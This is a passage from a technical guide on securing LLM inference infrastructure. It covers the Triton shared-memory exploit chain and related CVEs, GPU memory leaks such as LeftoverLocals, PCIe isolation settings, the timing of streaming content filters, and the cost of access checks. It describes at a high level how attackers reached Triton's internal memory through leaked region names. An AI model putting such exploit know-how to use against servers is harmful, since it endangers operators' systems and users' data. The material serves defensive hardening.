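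Everything then depends on the check at set-up. In NVIDIA's Triton server, that check applied to the wrong principal.

### The Triton chain of 2025

Triton lets a client pass tensors through shared memory instead of putting them in the request. NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* explains that the client must first create a region and register it with Triton. After that, a request refers to the region, and Triton reads input from it or writes output to it.

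Triton also uses shared memory internally. Its Python backend, which runs models written in Python, consists of a C++ component and a separate process that loads the model. The two communicate through a named shared memory region that holds both data and control structures. Some of Triton's other backends depend on the Python backend, so an operator may be running it without having chosen to.

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a caller could reach Triton's internal shared memory through the public registration function. An oversized request could make the Python backend fail and return an error message containing the full name of the internal region. The registration function then accepted that name without checking whether the region belonged to the caller or to Triton itself. A caller without credentials could therefore read and change Triton's private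 memory through ordinary inference requests.

When Triton opened the region, the operating system checked Triton's own permission, and Triton was allowed to open its own memory. This made Triton a confused deputy, like the convenience method in Java's class library. Only Triton had the information that the request came from somebody else, so only Triton could have refused it.

Wiz concluded that an attacker could go on to take over the server, steal models, read users' data and alter answers. The company withheld the details of the last step, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, supports the general claim. It lists remote code execution as a possible result and rates the severity 8.1 out of 10.

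None of the chain's three entries mentions the missing access check at registration. One INCIBE entry describes a write outside the permitted memory, and another, *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), describes the oversized request. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists CVE-2025-23334 as a read outside the permitted memory. The official descriptions of LiteLLM's preview functions also leave out the missing access check.

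Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its fixes on 4 August. Operators had to upgrade both the server and the Python backend to version 25.07. Wiz doesn't explain how NVIDIA changed the code.

A second team found a similar leak within weeks. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records that Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang, entrants in the Pwn2Own hacking contest, reported it on 3 June. This leak also came from an error message, in the component that manages shared memory. Rewriting one error message is therefore a weak fix, because others may contain the same information.

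### The follow-up and two earlier flaws

On 17 September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23329. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) classes the flaw as improper access control. According to the entry, an attacker could identify and access the Python backend's shared memory region and corrupt memory, which might stop the service. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* gives the severity as 7.5 and the first safe version as 25.08, which is itself now out of date. An operator who had installed 25.07 in August was therefore still exposed. The description suggests that 25.07 left another way to reach the same region.

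Triton's shared-memory functions already had known flaws in 2024. NVD's *CVE-2024-0088 Detail* describes improper memory access through these functions, which could stop the service or let a user tamper with data. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-0116* describes a user who releases a region while the server is still using it. The second flaw concerns revocation. When a client withdraws a region, the server has to finish or abort every request that uses it before releasing the memory, as Flask's object managers did with operations in progress.

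The shared-memory feature seems to have been built for speed, since Wiz explains that it avoids transfers over the network. Neither Wiz nor the vulnerability records give speed as the reason for the missing check, and the design makes that unlikely because a client registers a region once and can then use it for many requests. If a check at registration took 100 microseconds and the region served 10,000 requests, the check would add an average of 10 nanoseconds to each.

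Operators can reduce the risk without waiting for NVIDIA. The pre-built server enables every function, including the shared-memory ones, but NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* advises exposing only what the service needs. Text services usually don't need the shared-memory functions. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* also describes a beta option that puts groups of functions behind separate credentials. Running the server under the restricted user account that NVIDIA supplies limits what an attacker gains after a takeover, but it doesn't protect the internal region, because Triton needs access to that region under any account.

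### Why an unguessed name is not an access check

The name that Wiz published ends in an identifier in a standard random format, with 122 random bits. If those bits are unpredictable, the number of possible names is

$$2^{122}\approx 5.3\times 10^{36}$$

At a billion guesses a second, finding the right name would take about $8\times10^{19}$ years on average, so a developer could reasonably have thought that no outsider would ever present it.

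An API key is also a long random value that gateways accept as proof of permission, but developers know it is a secret, so they try to link it to an account and keep it out of logs. A region's name exists so that programs and engineers can refer to the region. Including it in an error message is normally good practice because it helps whoever has to fix the error.

Triton also had no record of which principal could use which shared-memory name, so its registration function could not have distinguished authorised callers from unauthorised ones. By contrast, a gateway that receives the same API key from two callers can still identify which customer to charge and whose key to revoke.

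Triton could block every name that begins with its own internal prefix. That would stop this chain, but it would not protect an internal region that a developer later added with a different prefix. A stronger fix is for the server to create the region itself, record which authenticated client asked for it, and check the caller against that record on every later use. Alternatively, on Linux, a local client can open the region and pass the open descriptor to the server through a local socket. The operating system then checks the client's permission instead of the server's, and the server doesn't need the region's name.

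### Containers that use the host's shared memory

Linux normally gives each container its own namespace for shared memory, so a program in one container can't find or open another container's regions. Docker's --ipc=host option puts a container in the host's namespace, which removes the barrier between that container, the host and any other container with the same option. The file permissions on each region still apply, but they offer little protection if several containers run as root, as many do. A program in the shared namespace can also list the region names in a directory, so it can learn them without an error message that leaks them.

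Operators use the option because Docker gives a container only 64 megabytes of shared memory by default, and processes that split a model across several GPUs can need more. The --shm-size option raises the limit while keeping the namespace private, and the memory is just as fast. If two containers need to share memory, Docker can let just those two share a namespace.

Using the host's namespace is safe when one principal controls every program on the machine, but even then it rarely has any benefit beyond saving the operator from choosing a size for the shared memory. Programs use shared memory for speed, but convenience better explains why operators use the host's namespace.

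### Direct transfers between network cards and accelerators

When a KV cache arrives from another machine, the network card usually writes it to main memory, and a second copy then moves it to the GPU. With GPUDirect RDMA, the card writes straight into GPU memory. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* explains that the operator needs compatible cards and drivers, and either an extra kernel module or a recent Linux feature for sharing buffers between devices. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, relies heavily on these direct transfers.

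The direct route saves at least one copy, which would take about a tenth of a second for the contract's gibibyte of cache at the copying speed assumed earlier. It also prevents software on the processor from inspecting or refusing the data before it reaches the accelerator. The driver and card still limit which parts of GPU memory the card may write to, but they set those limits when a program registers the memory, not at each transfer. The arrangement is safe if the program is entitled to everything in the memory it registers and the machine at the other end has proved its identity.

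### PCIe access control and address translation

A second setting, Access Control Services (ACS), determines the path that direct transfers take. GPUs and network cards connect to the processor through PCI Express (PCIe), the machine's internal bus, often with several devices behind one switch. When ACS is on, the switch can send traffic between its devices up to the processor, where the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates each address and checks whether the sending device may use it. When ACS is off, the switch forwards the traffic directly to the other device, bypassing the IOMMU.

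NVIDIA tells operators of bare-metal systems, which run without virtual machines, to switch ACS off. It warns that the detour through the processor causes "a significant performance reduction or even a hang". This meets the standard for a documented speed motive, though NVIDIA gives no measurements. Supermicro, a server maker, was already giving similar advice around 2015, when it told a customer that two GPUs on the same card needed ACS off to reach their proper bandwidth.

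The likely slowdown depends on how many devices share the path to the processor. Suppose four GPUs sit behind one switch, and every link, including the one to the processor, carries 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. With direct forwarding, the first GPU can send to the second while the third sends to the fourth, totaling 128 gigabytes a second. If both transfers go through the processor, they share one link and the total falls to 64. A transfer running alone might slow down much less.

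On some machines, NVIDIA suggests switching off the check by disabling input-output virtualization in the firmware settings. This does more than direct transfers require, because it also turns off the IOMMU's checks on devices that read or write main memory. The operator can keep those checks by changing ACS only on the switches between the devices. On one family of switches, the operator can do this from the operating system but has to repeat it after each reboot.

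Disabling ACS is safe when one party controls all the devices behind the switch and the software that drives them. The driver still limits which GPU memory an ordinary program can read. But an attacker who compromised one device's firmware could use that device to read or change its neighbours' memory without going through the IOMMU.

Virtual machines don't have this option, because they require ACS. NVIDIA instead recommends turning on Address Translation Services (ATS) in the network cards to get full speed inside a virtual machine. A card with ATS requests a translated address from the IOMMU once, stores the result and reuses it for later transfers. The stored address is another cached permission, which the system can revoke by ordering the card to delete it and waiting for confirmation. However, the IOMMU normally accepts addresses that the card marks as already translated, so ATS is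 safe only if tenants can't alter the card's firmware.

### LeftoverLocals: memory that nobody cleared

Even a perfect check on who may use a piece of memory doesn't protect the previous user's data if that data is still there when the next user gets access. The Protection Analysis project listed this kind of flaw in 1978. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that it affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. The data leaked from local memory, a small, fast store in each GPU compute unit where programs keep numbers they use repeatedly.

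*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes tests of whether one program could read data that another had left in a GPU's local memory. One program wrote a known value there, and a second program then looked for it. The team tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on devices from three makers. Google later observed it on some GPUs from a fourth, Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices weren't affected, and the team saw no leak on the Intel hardware it tested.

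An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, and leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time a GPU program ran. For a model with 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers, that comes to

$$33\times 5.5\approx 181\ \text{megabytes per query}$$

The team used this data to reconstruct another user's chat answers, with some repeated, missing or wrong words. The leak crossed container boundaries and, unlike Meltdown, required no timing measurements. The reconstruction was easier because the model's weights were public, so the team didn't have to steal them, and because the team had replaced one of the chat program's calculations with its own, more typical version.

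The spying program also had to run on the same GPU while the other user was working. A customer who only sends prompts can't do that. Trail of Bits thought cloud providers probably didn't share GPUs in a way that allowed this kind of spying, but had no conclusive evidence.

The fix is to clear local memory after each GPU program ends and before the next one starts. Mesa, an open-source graphics driver, already cleared it on AMD hardware, but with a separate GPU program, so another user's program could run between the original program and the clearing. The GPU therefore has to treat the original program and the clearing as a single step that nothing can interrupt. Browsers that use the WebGPU interface weren't affected because WebGPU initialises local memory and checks accesses to it, though this slows programs significantly.

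AMD started releasing its fix in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. AMD's data-centre accelerators support the mode on bare metal from version 6.2.4 or 6.3.1 of AMD's ROCm computing software, depending on the accelerator. The mode is off by default, so an operator who updates the software but doesn't turn it on is still exposed. For some consumer cards, AMD's July 2025 notice still listed a target date of October 2025 for a fix, more than two years after AMD acknowledged the report.

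AMD expects the slowdown to come mostly from the loss of parallel work and less from the clearing. If four programs each keep a quarter of the GPU busy, running them one after another could take up to four times as long as running them together. An operator who runs a single engine on each GPU would lose very little, because no other process would have run alongside it.

The other makers' fixes were incomplete when Trail of Bits published. Apple confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked data in January 2024. Qualcomm had released a patch for some devices, and Imagination issued a fix in December 2023.

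Speed may be the reason for leaving the memory uncleared, but this is an inference. Trail of Bits points out that makers first developed GPUs for graphics, where performance was critical and earlier security flaws had rarely mattered much. AMD warns that its new mode reduces performance but doesn't say that this is why the mode is off by default.

### Later findings on AMD hardware

The leaks found since 2024 affect other kinds of GPU memory. *Whispering Pixels* describes a way to recover leftover pixel data from a GPU's registers, and AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* recommends the same off-by-default mode against it. In February 2025, AMD disclosed that its Linux drivers also hadn't properly cleared global memory between processes. An engine keeps the model's weights and the KV cache in global memory, the GPU's main store, so a leak there could be much larger. According to AMD's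 *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, Linux 6.10 fixed the flaw, and the Instinct accelerators from the MI100 to the MI300X weren't affected.

Virtual machines have had similar problems. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that firmware on several accelerators hadn't properly cleaned up registers that virtual machines share. An attacker needed administrator rights inside one virtual machine, and AMD rated the severity at 4.6 out of 10. The same notice describes a more serious flaw, rated 8.8, in the part of the GPU that handles JPEG images. This flaw might let one virtual machine or process read and change another's data.

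AMD released the fixes for its Instinct accelerators between December 2024 and June 2025, so operators who kept their software current already had the fixes when AMD announced the flaws. But a tenant who shares a GPU through virtual machines still depends on the manufacturer to find and close every such leak.

### Which settings to use on which machine

The choice depends mainly on who can run programs on the machine. The law firm and its competitor only send prompts, so a machine that runs only the provider's own engine counts as dedicated, even if it serves hundreds of tenants. Triton's shared-memory functions are an exception, because callers could exploit them through requests alone.

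| Setting | Dedicated machine | Shared, trusted tenants | Shared, untrusted tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton's shared-memory functions | Off, unless local clients send large inputs | Separate credentials | Off |
| Host's shared memory in containers | Rarely useful | Off | Off |
| Direct transfers from card to GPU | On | On, within one team's devices | On, within one tenant's devices |
| ACS | Off on the switches involved | On if the teams use virtual machines | On, with ATS for speed |
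| AMD's clearing mode | Off if one engine has the whole GPU | On if teams share a GPU and hold confidential data | On if tenants share a GPU |

On a dedicated machine, the operator should first restrict Triton's functions and give each container enough private shared memory. The operator can then enable direct transfers and switch off ACS, leaving the IOMMU on for traffic to main memory. If the machine has only one GPU, or its GPUs already communicate over a separate link such as NVIDIA's NVLink, switching off ACS may have no benefit, and the operator can leave it on.

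Trusted tenants might be teams in one company that each run their own models. Giving each team a separate user account, private shared memory and a whole GPU prevents most accidental leaks without slowing any calculations. If there are too few GPUs for that, the next choice is the clearing mode, and the company has to decide whether protecting the data is worth losing parallel work.

A provider should first give each untrusted tenant a whole GPU inside a virtual machine, with Access Control Services (ACS) on. The provider must also clear the GPU's memory before giving it to the next tenant. Address Translation Services (ATS) can then recover some of the speed. If a tenant still needs faster transfers, the provider should move that tenant to a dedicated machine and switch ACS off there.

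## Choosing when content filters run during streaming

A provider can secure the memory and links behind an answer and still send text that the user shouldn't receive. Many services therefore run a content filter on the model's output to detect hate speech, personal data, copied song lyrics and other unwanted material. If the service streams answers as the model writes them, the operator has to decide when the filter runs. The service can hold text until it passes the filter, or show text immediately and stop the stream if the filter flags it.

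When a system streams text before filtering it, the check happens after the user has access. A content filter isn't quite an access check, because it judges the text and not the requester's rights, but if either is postponed, the user already has the text when the check fails. Unlike a cached permission, which was at least correct when the system stored it, the streamed text hasn't been checked at all when the user sees it. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all offer the option to stream before filtering and say in their documentation that its purpose is to reduce delay.

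### What users can see before a verdict

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two filtering modes for its Azure OpenAI service. By default, the service collects text in a buffer, filters it and releases it in chunks. With the Asynchronous Filter, it sends each token immediately and runs the filter at the same time. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops. Microsoft guarantees that the service will signal this within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or about 250 tokens at four characters per token.

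Microsoft first offered this mode only to approved customers, because some harmful text might get through (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Now any customer with permission to change the filter settings can turn it on. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for web developers, passes on users' advice to switch to this mode when text arrives slowly in big chunks. Developers who follow that advice also change when the filter runs.

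Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from several companies, offers a similar choice. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode scans every chunk before the user gets it. In asynchronous mode, chunks are sent as soon as they are ready, and the filter blocks only chunks that come after it finds a problem. The guide gives no limit on how much text can reach the user before then, so operators have to measure it.

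NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that operators can use to add filters, which it calls "rails", to models they run themselves. Operators have to switch on streaming with output rails. Once they do, the toolkit sends text before checking it by default. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains that the toolkit collects 200 tokens, sends them to the user, then checks them and continues only if they pass. A user could therefore see up to 200 tokens that the filter then rejects. Setting stream_first to false makes the toolkit check the text before sending it.

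NVIDIA's documentation and its blog post *Stream Smarter and Safer* differ on how much time the default saves. In the documentation, both modes wait for 200 tokens to accumulate, so showing text before checking it saves only the time the check takes. The blog post describes tokens reaching the user as the model generates them, while the toolkit collects a copy for checking. At 80 tokens a second, the first text would appear 2.5 seconds sooner if the blog post is right than if the documentation is. An operator can find out which is right by timing the first token in the installed version.

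### How much text gets through, and how long users wait

Suppose a model generates 80 tokens a second and the service shows them immediately. If the verdict on an offending passage arrives 0.5 seconds late, the user receives another

$$80\times 0.5=40\ \text{tokens}$$

before the stream stops. Someone who reads four words a second would get through about two words in that time, so most of the 40 tokens could disappear unread. A program that receives the stream has all of them.

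Now suppose the service holds text in chunks of $c$ tokens, the model generates $r$ tokens a second, and each check takes $t$ seconds. The first token has to wait for its chunk to fill and for the check to finish. With 50-token chunks and a 0.2-second check, the delay is about

$$\frac{c}{r}+t=\frac{50}{80}+0.2\approx 0.8\ \text{seconds}$$

About three-quarters of this delay comes from waiting for the chunk to fill, so a smaller chunk would help more than a faster filter. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. A filter that fast would reduce the total delay only to about 0.7 seconds.

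The delay can stay constant as the answer gets longer if the model keeps generating during each check. If a filter checks a 500-token answer in ten chunks and each check takes 0.2 seconds, the answer finishes only 0.2 seconds later than it would without a filter. Stopping generation for every check would add two seconds. If a check takes longer than generating a chunk, unchecked text builds up unless several checks can run at once.

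Chunk size also matters when the service shows text before checking it, because the filter still examines text a chunk at a time. In the worst case, the offending passage begins with the first token of a chunk. The user then receives the whole chunk, plus whatever the model generates during the check, for a total of $c+rt$ tokens. The table uses the same speed and check time and assumes that generation continues during checks.

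| Chunk size | Delay to first text if held | Most tokens exposed if shown first | Checks per 500-token answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 tokens | 0.45 seconds | 36 | 25 |
| 50 tokens | 0.83 seconds | 66 | 10 |
| 128 tokens | 1.8 seconds | 144 | 4 |
| 200 tokens | 2.7 seconds | 216 | 3 |

According to its documentation, NeMo Guardrails waits for each verdict before releasing more text, so it would expose at most 200 tokens in the last row, not 216.

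Small chunks look better in both middle columns, but they require more checks and give the filter less context. NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for filters that need context, such as those that look for invented facts, and warns that chunks of 128 may miss violations that span two chunks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets a much shorter default interval of 50 characters for its agents, programs in which a model can take actions as well as write text. That is about 12 tokens, which the model in this example would produce in 0.16 seconds, less time than a single 0.2-second check takes.

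### Handling a late verdict

Late filtering rules out some functions, such as masking sensitive details, which has to happen before the text leaves the server. Bedrock can replace an account number with a label, for instance, but AWS doesn't support masking in asynchronous mode. Microsoft tells developers who use the Asynchronous Filter to have their own application remove flagged text from the user's screen.

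The service reports verdicts in separate messages, each with the start and end positions of the text it covers. These positions count from the beginning of the prompt, so the application has to convert them to positions in the answer. In Microsoft's example of a blocked response, one message marks a passage of about 990 characters as safe in four categories, including hate and violence. The next message flags the same passage as protected song lyrics. An application that treated the first message as clearance would leave the lyrics on the screen. The check_offset field shows how far filtering is complete, and it hadn't advanced in this example.

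The application also has to keep the connection open after the model finishes. In Microsoft's example of an acceptable answer, the last filter verdict arrives after the message marking the answer complete. An application that closed the connection at that message would miss a violation in the final sentences.

NeMo Guardrails reports a violation by sending an error object in the stream, then ends the stream. NVIDIA leaves it to the caller to handle the error. Its sample code prints each piece as it arrives, so an application copied from the sample would print the error after the offending text and leave that text in place.

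tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends removing the offending passage and showing the user that something has gone. That is better than cutting the connection without explanation, since the user might otherwise take the fragment for a complete answer. The application should remove the passage from the saved conversation as well. Otherwise it may reappear when the user reloads the page, or go back to the model with the next question.

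A service that checks an answer only after sending all of it can't stop users from receiving text that breaks its rules. The developers of a language-model extension for TYPO3, a website management system, call their end-of-stream check an audit because it records violations but can't retract the text. The records can still help them find prompts that lead to violations.

### Gaps that remain when the service holds text

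Users can still see objectionable text even when the system holds each chunk until a filter has checked it. Suppose an answer contains a 12-digit account number and a chunk ends after the sixth digit. Six digits may look harmless, so the filter lets them through to the user. NeMo Guardrails includes the last 50 tokens of each chunk in the next check, which lets the filter recognise the full number. It can then block the second half, but the user has already received the first half.

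The filter may also fail to run. According to the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, if the filter was down or too slow, Azure completed the request without it and put an error message in the response. Microsoft's example was a non-streaming request, and its current streaming guide doesn't cover this case. Applications that must never show unfiltered text should withhold any response that contains this error.

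Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway add-on that sends text to Amazon's filter. By default, the add-on checks only prompts. It can also check answers, collecting 50 tokens before each check, for example. Changing this buffer size doesn't affect what users see unless the operator also turns on output checks.

### Output that can't be taken back

The choice of mode depends mostly on whether removing text after it appears would undo the harm. If a writing assistant produces a crude joke, deleting it half a second later leaves little damage. Microsoft suggests the Asynchronous Filter for creative writing assistants and internal development tools, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to its guardrails library, similarly suggests streaming for low-risk uses and completing all checks before showing output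 where compliance is critical.

Disclosures are different because a recipient may copy a patient's diagnosis or a password, or a program may store it or pass it on, before the filter finishes checking it. The service should hold such text until the filter has checked it. Even then, a content filter is a poor main defence for the law firm, since it can miss contract terms just as the detectors for shared caches can. An access check that keeps the competitor's contract out of the prompt protects the contract even when the filter would miss its terms.

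Copyright can also make it legally too late to withdraw an output once the user has received it. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over its models' output, but warns that this may not cover material flagged only after delivery. A company that relies on this promise has a reason to use the default mode even if its users would never notice a passage disappearing.

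Tool actions need the strictest treatment because stopping the text stream cannot undo an email the agent has sent, a database change or a payment. The application can still stream the agent's explanation while it waits for the filter to check the action, since users rarely need to watch a tool call being written.

A filter on an agent's final answer doesn't check the actions the agent takes through tools. Microsoft lists four points at which its guardrails can check an agent: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks were still in preview in June 2026, and they run only if the operator has configured them. If an agent has its own guardrail, it entirely replaces the one on the underlying model. A team that sets up strict filtering for a model could therefore still leave every tool call unscanned by giving the agent a guardrail that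 covers only input and output.

Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes putting the check instead in a gateway that all of the agents' tool calls pass through, so that operators define the rules once. Wherever the check runs, passing a content filter doesn't give an agent permission to act. A harmless-looking request to delete a file still needs an access check to confirm that the user may delete it.

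### Shortening the wait without showing unchecked text

Operators can sometimes hold back only the sensitive part of an answer. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* for Drupal, a website system, streams ordinary text but holds back anything between two agreed markers and shows a replacement message instead. If the held text exceeds a limit, 8,192 bytes by default, the software evaluates it at once, so a missing end marker can't fill the memory. The filter depends on the sensitive text carrying the markers, so it suits internal notes with a fixed format better than personal details that could appear anywhere.

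Checks on the prompt can run while the model generates its response. NVIDIA's release notes, as reproduced by Gitpedia, describe a NeMo Guardrails feature that does this when streaming is off. The user receives nothing until the checks pass, so the overlap shortens the wait without exposing text early. If the filter rejects the prompt, the computing time spent on the response is wasted.

A service with mixed traffic can use more than one mode. On Bedrock, the mode is a field in each request, so a gateway can choose asynchronous filtering for a brainstorming tool and synchronous filtering for a medical one. On Azure, a request can specify a guardrail in a header, which overrides the deployment's guardrail. That should allow the same choice, but Microsoft describes the streaming mode as a deployment setting, so the operator should test this first. In both cases, the gateway has to set the value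 and discard any that the caller supplies, as it does with the cache salt.

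## Deciding whether a shortcut is worth keeping

Developers who skip a check for speed seldom publish how much time they save. PyTorch's developers and NVIDIA, for example, give no figures. An operator who inherits such a shortcut has to find out what the check would really add:

1. Run the service with the full check, on production hardware and with realistic traffic. Then run it on the same test system with only the check removed.
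2. Express the difference as a share of the delay that users notice, and as a share of throughput, the number of tokens the service produces per second.
3. If the share is too large, make the check cheaper and measure again.
4. Consider an exception only if the cheaper check is still too slow.

A test of a shortcut has to measure the speed of the whole service, because the time one check takes is a poor guide to how much it slows the service. In Java, for example, restoring the skipped checks made single calls several times slower but whole programs at most 1% slower.

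### One slow check or many fast ones

Suppose a service sends the first token of an answer after 150 milliseconds and another token every 15 milliseconds. A permission lookup at the gateway takes 2 milliseconds and happens once per request, so it lengthens the time to first token by

$$\frac{2}{150}\approx 1.3\%$$

Now suppose the model has 80 layers, split across GPUs that exchange results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. If a check adds 20 microseconds to each exchange, every token takes longer by

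$$160\times 0.02=3.2\ \text{milliseconds},\qquad \frac{3.2}{15}\approx 21\%$$

Checking one exchange takes a hundredth as long as the lookup, but over a 500-token answer the exchange checks add about 1.6 seconds, while the lookup still adds 2 milliseconds.

Someone reading the answer as it appears wouldn't notice the slowdown from the access checks, since the service still generates about 55 tokens a second with them. But a program that needs the whole answer before it can continue would have to wait longer. The provider would also need 21% more GPUs to handle the same traffic if the GPUs sit idle during the checks.

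This kind of multiplication predicts real results fairly well. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) describes tests of Llama-3.1-8B, which needs 64 exchanges per token when two GPUs share each layer. A small exchange took 143 microseconds over an ordinary TCP connection and 27 with RDMA's direct memory transfers. Multiplying the difference by 64 predicts a saving of 7.4 milliseconds per token. The measured savings were 7 to 11 milliseconds, depending on the number format.

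The faster exchanges also changed which layout was best. Over TCP, the model ran faster when each GPU held half of the layers and passed its result on, but with RDMA it ran faster when every layer was split across the GPUs. A check that slows each exchange could make the first layout faster again, so a team should find the best layout with the check on and the best with it off, then compare the two.

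### What authorization adds at the gateway

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay that PayPal's gateway for language models adds. The test sent about 2,260 requests a second to a simulated model through two gateway instances, each with four virtual processors. The median delay was 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests were delayed by at most 11 milliseconds. The median delay would be 2.7% of a 150-millisecond time to first token.

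That figure includes choosing the model, fetching the provider's credential and rewriting the request, so access checks account for only part of it. But all the simulated users shared one credential, and the gateway answered every authentication from its cache. An operator who repeats the test should use about as many different keys as the real service has. Otherwise the test will measure cache lookups instead of full access checks.

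A separate policy engine, which compares each request with a set of rules, can take longer. *ARACDE* (2026) describes putting one such engine, Cedar, in front of databases. Each query took 5 to 7 milliseconds longer, but median throughput fell by only 1.3% on one database and 3.9% on MySQL, close to the normal variation between runs. The database could probably work on other transactions while one waited for approval.

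How an engine searches its access rules can affect the speed of a check more than how many rules there are. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an engine that read its rules in order took 0.06 milliseconds with 10 rules and 17.2 with 5,000. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 108 milliseconds. The test always put the matching rule last, which is the worst case for this design. Improving the search would help an operator facing those delays more than dropping the check. Cedar indexes its rules by type, and in *ARACDE*'s tests a decision took about 1.6 milliseconds once there were ten or more rules. The two tests used different systems, so their results show how each design scales but can't establish which engine is faster.

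Checks between a service's internal components also add delay to each call. *SafeNom* (2026) reports an average of 0.16 milliseconds per call and less than 4 milliseconds for a typical request. At that average, an agent's task involving 500 internal calls would take an extra 80 milliseconds, which is little for a task that takes minutes.

### What confidential inference adds

Confidential computing is a hardware mode that keeps the operator of a machine from reading what a tenant runs on it. The hardware encrypts the tenant's main memory and the traffic between processor and GPU. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300, it also encrypts the traffic between GPUs. Attestation proves which software the machine is running before the tenant sends it any secrets.

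Published slowdowns range from about 1% to more than 100%. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the lowest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found similar slowdowns with a tuned engine and much larger ones with a standard engine. Two companies that sell confidential AI services also found large slowdowns: Phala, in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), and Tinfoil, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's Anonym, tested a GPU from the previous generation, Hopper.

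| Measured by | Hardware and engine | Model and load | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server, tuned SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | Throughput 1.0 to 7.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | Throughput about 3% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | Throughput 34 to 39% lower |
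| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | GPT-OSS-120B, about one request a second | Throughput 1.1% lower |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Gemma-4-26B, continuous decoding | Throughput 27.6% lower |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, vLLM | Kimi K2.6, one request at a time | Each token takes 118% longer |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | Time to first token 21.8% longer |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | Time to first token 27.8% longer |

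A provider that loses 3% of its throughput needs about 3% more GPUs to serve the same traffic, while one that loses 27.6% needs 38% more.

Much of this spread comes from the engine. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM, the engine sent about 185 commands per decoding step, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

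Standard SGLang lost so much because its scheduler had to wait while each token was copied back from the GPU. Moving that copy to a separate thread, along with a few other changes, typically kept the loss to about 1% or less for a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of vLLM's loss on another model by changing one scheduling setting. When the engine restored a stored KV cache from main memory, confidential mode raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and the same scheduling change brought it down to 413.

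Encryption may account for little of the delay in communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell, which encrypts the links between GPUs, and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, which doesn't. They attribute most of the delay to fixed setup work in NVIDIA's firmware. An operator who turned off the encryption could therefore lose its protection without saving much time.

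The throughput loss from confidential mode also depends on answer length. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.4% loss with 256-token answers and about 3% with 2,048-token answers. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss for the longer answers to 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. The four-GPU layout also kept 94% of the throughput with half the hardware, so this team had a reason to switch to it even without confidential mode.

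A careless measurement can easily be wrong by more than these differences. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss when the real loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They restarted the machine between later runs and repeated the most important test five times in each mode.

The measured slowdown also depends on the load, so testing at only one load can mislead. With 32 requests in progress on the H100, when only the confidential service had reached capacity, Wang and colleagues recorded a median time to first token of 20.8 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. At 40 and 50 requests, when both services were at capacity, the difference was only 9.7%.

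### Keeping the check but moving its cost

A team can often avoid repeating a slow check by using a capability, a token that carries a permission. The gateway does the 2-millisecond lookup once, then signs a statement that this request belongs to the law firm and may read the firm's cache blocks for the next 30 seconds. Each machine that receives the statement only has to verify the signature, which should take microseconds with an HMAC, as it does for the cache salt.

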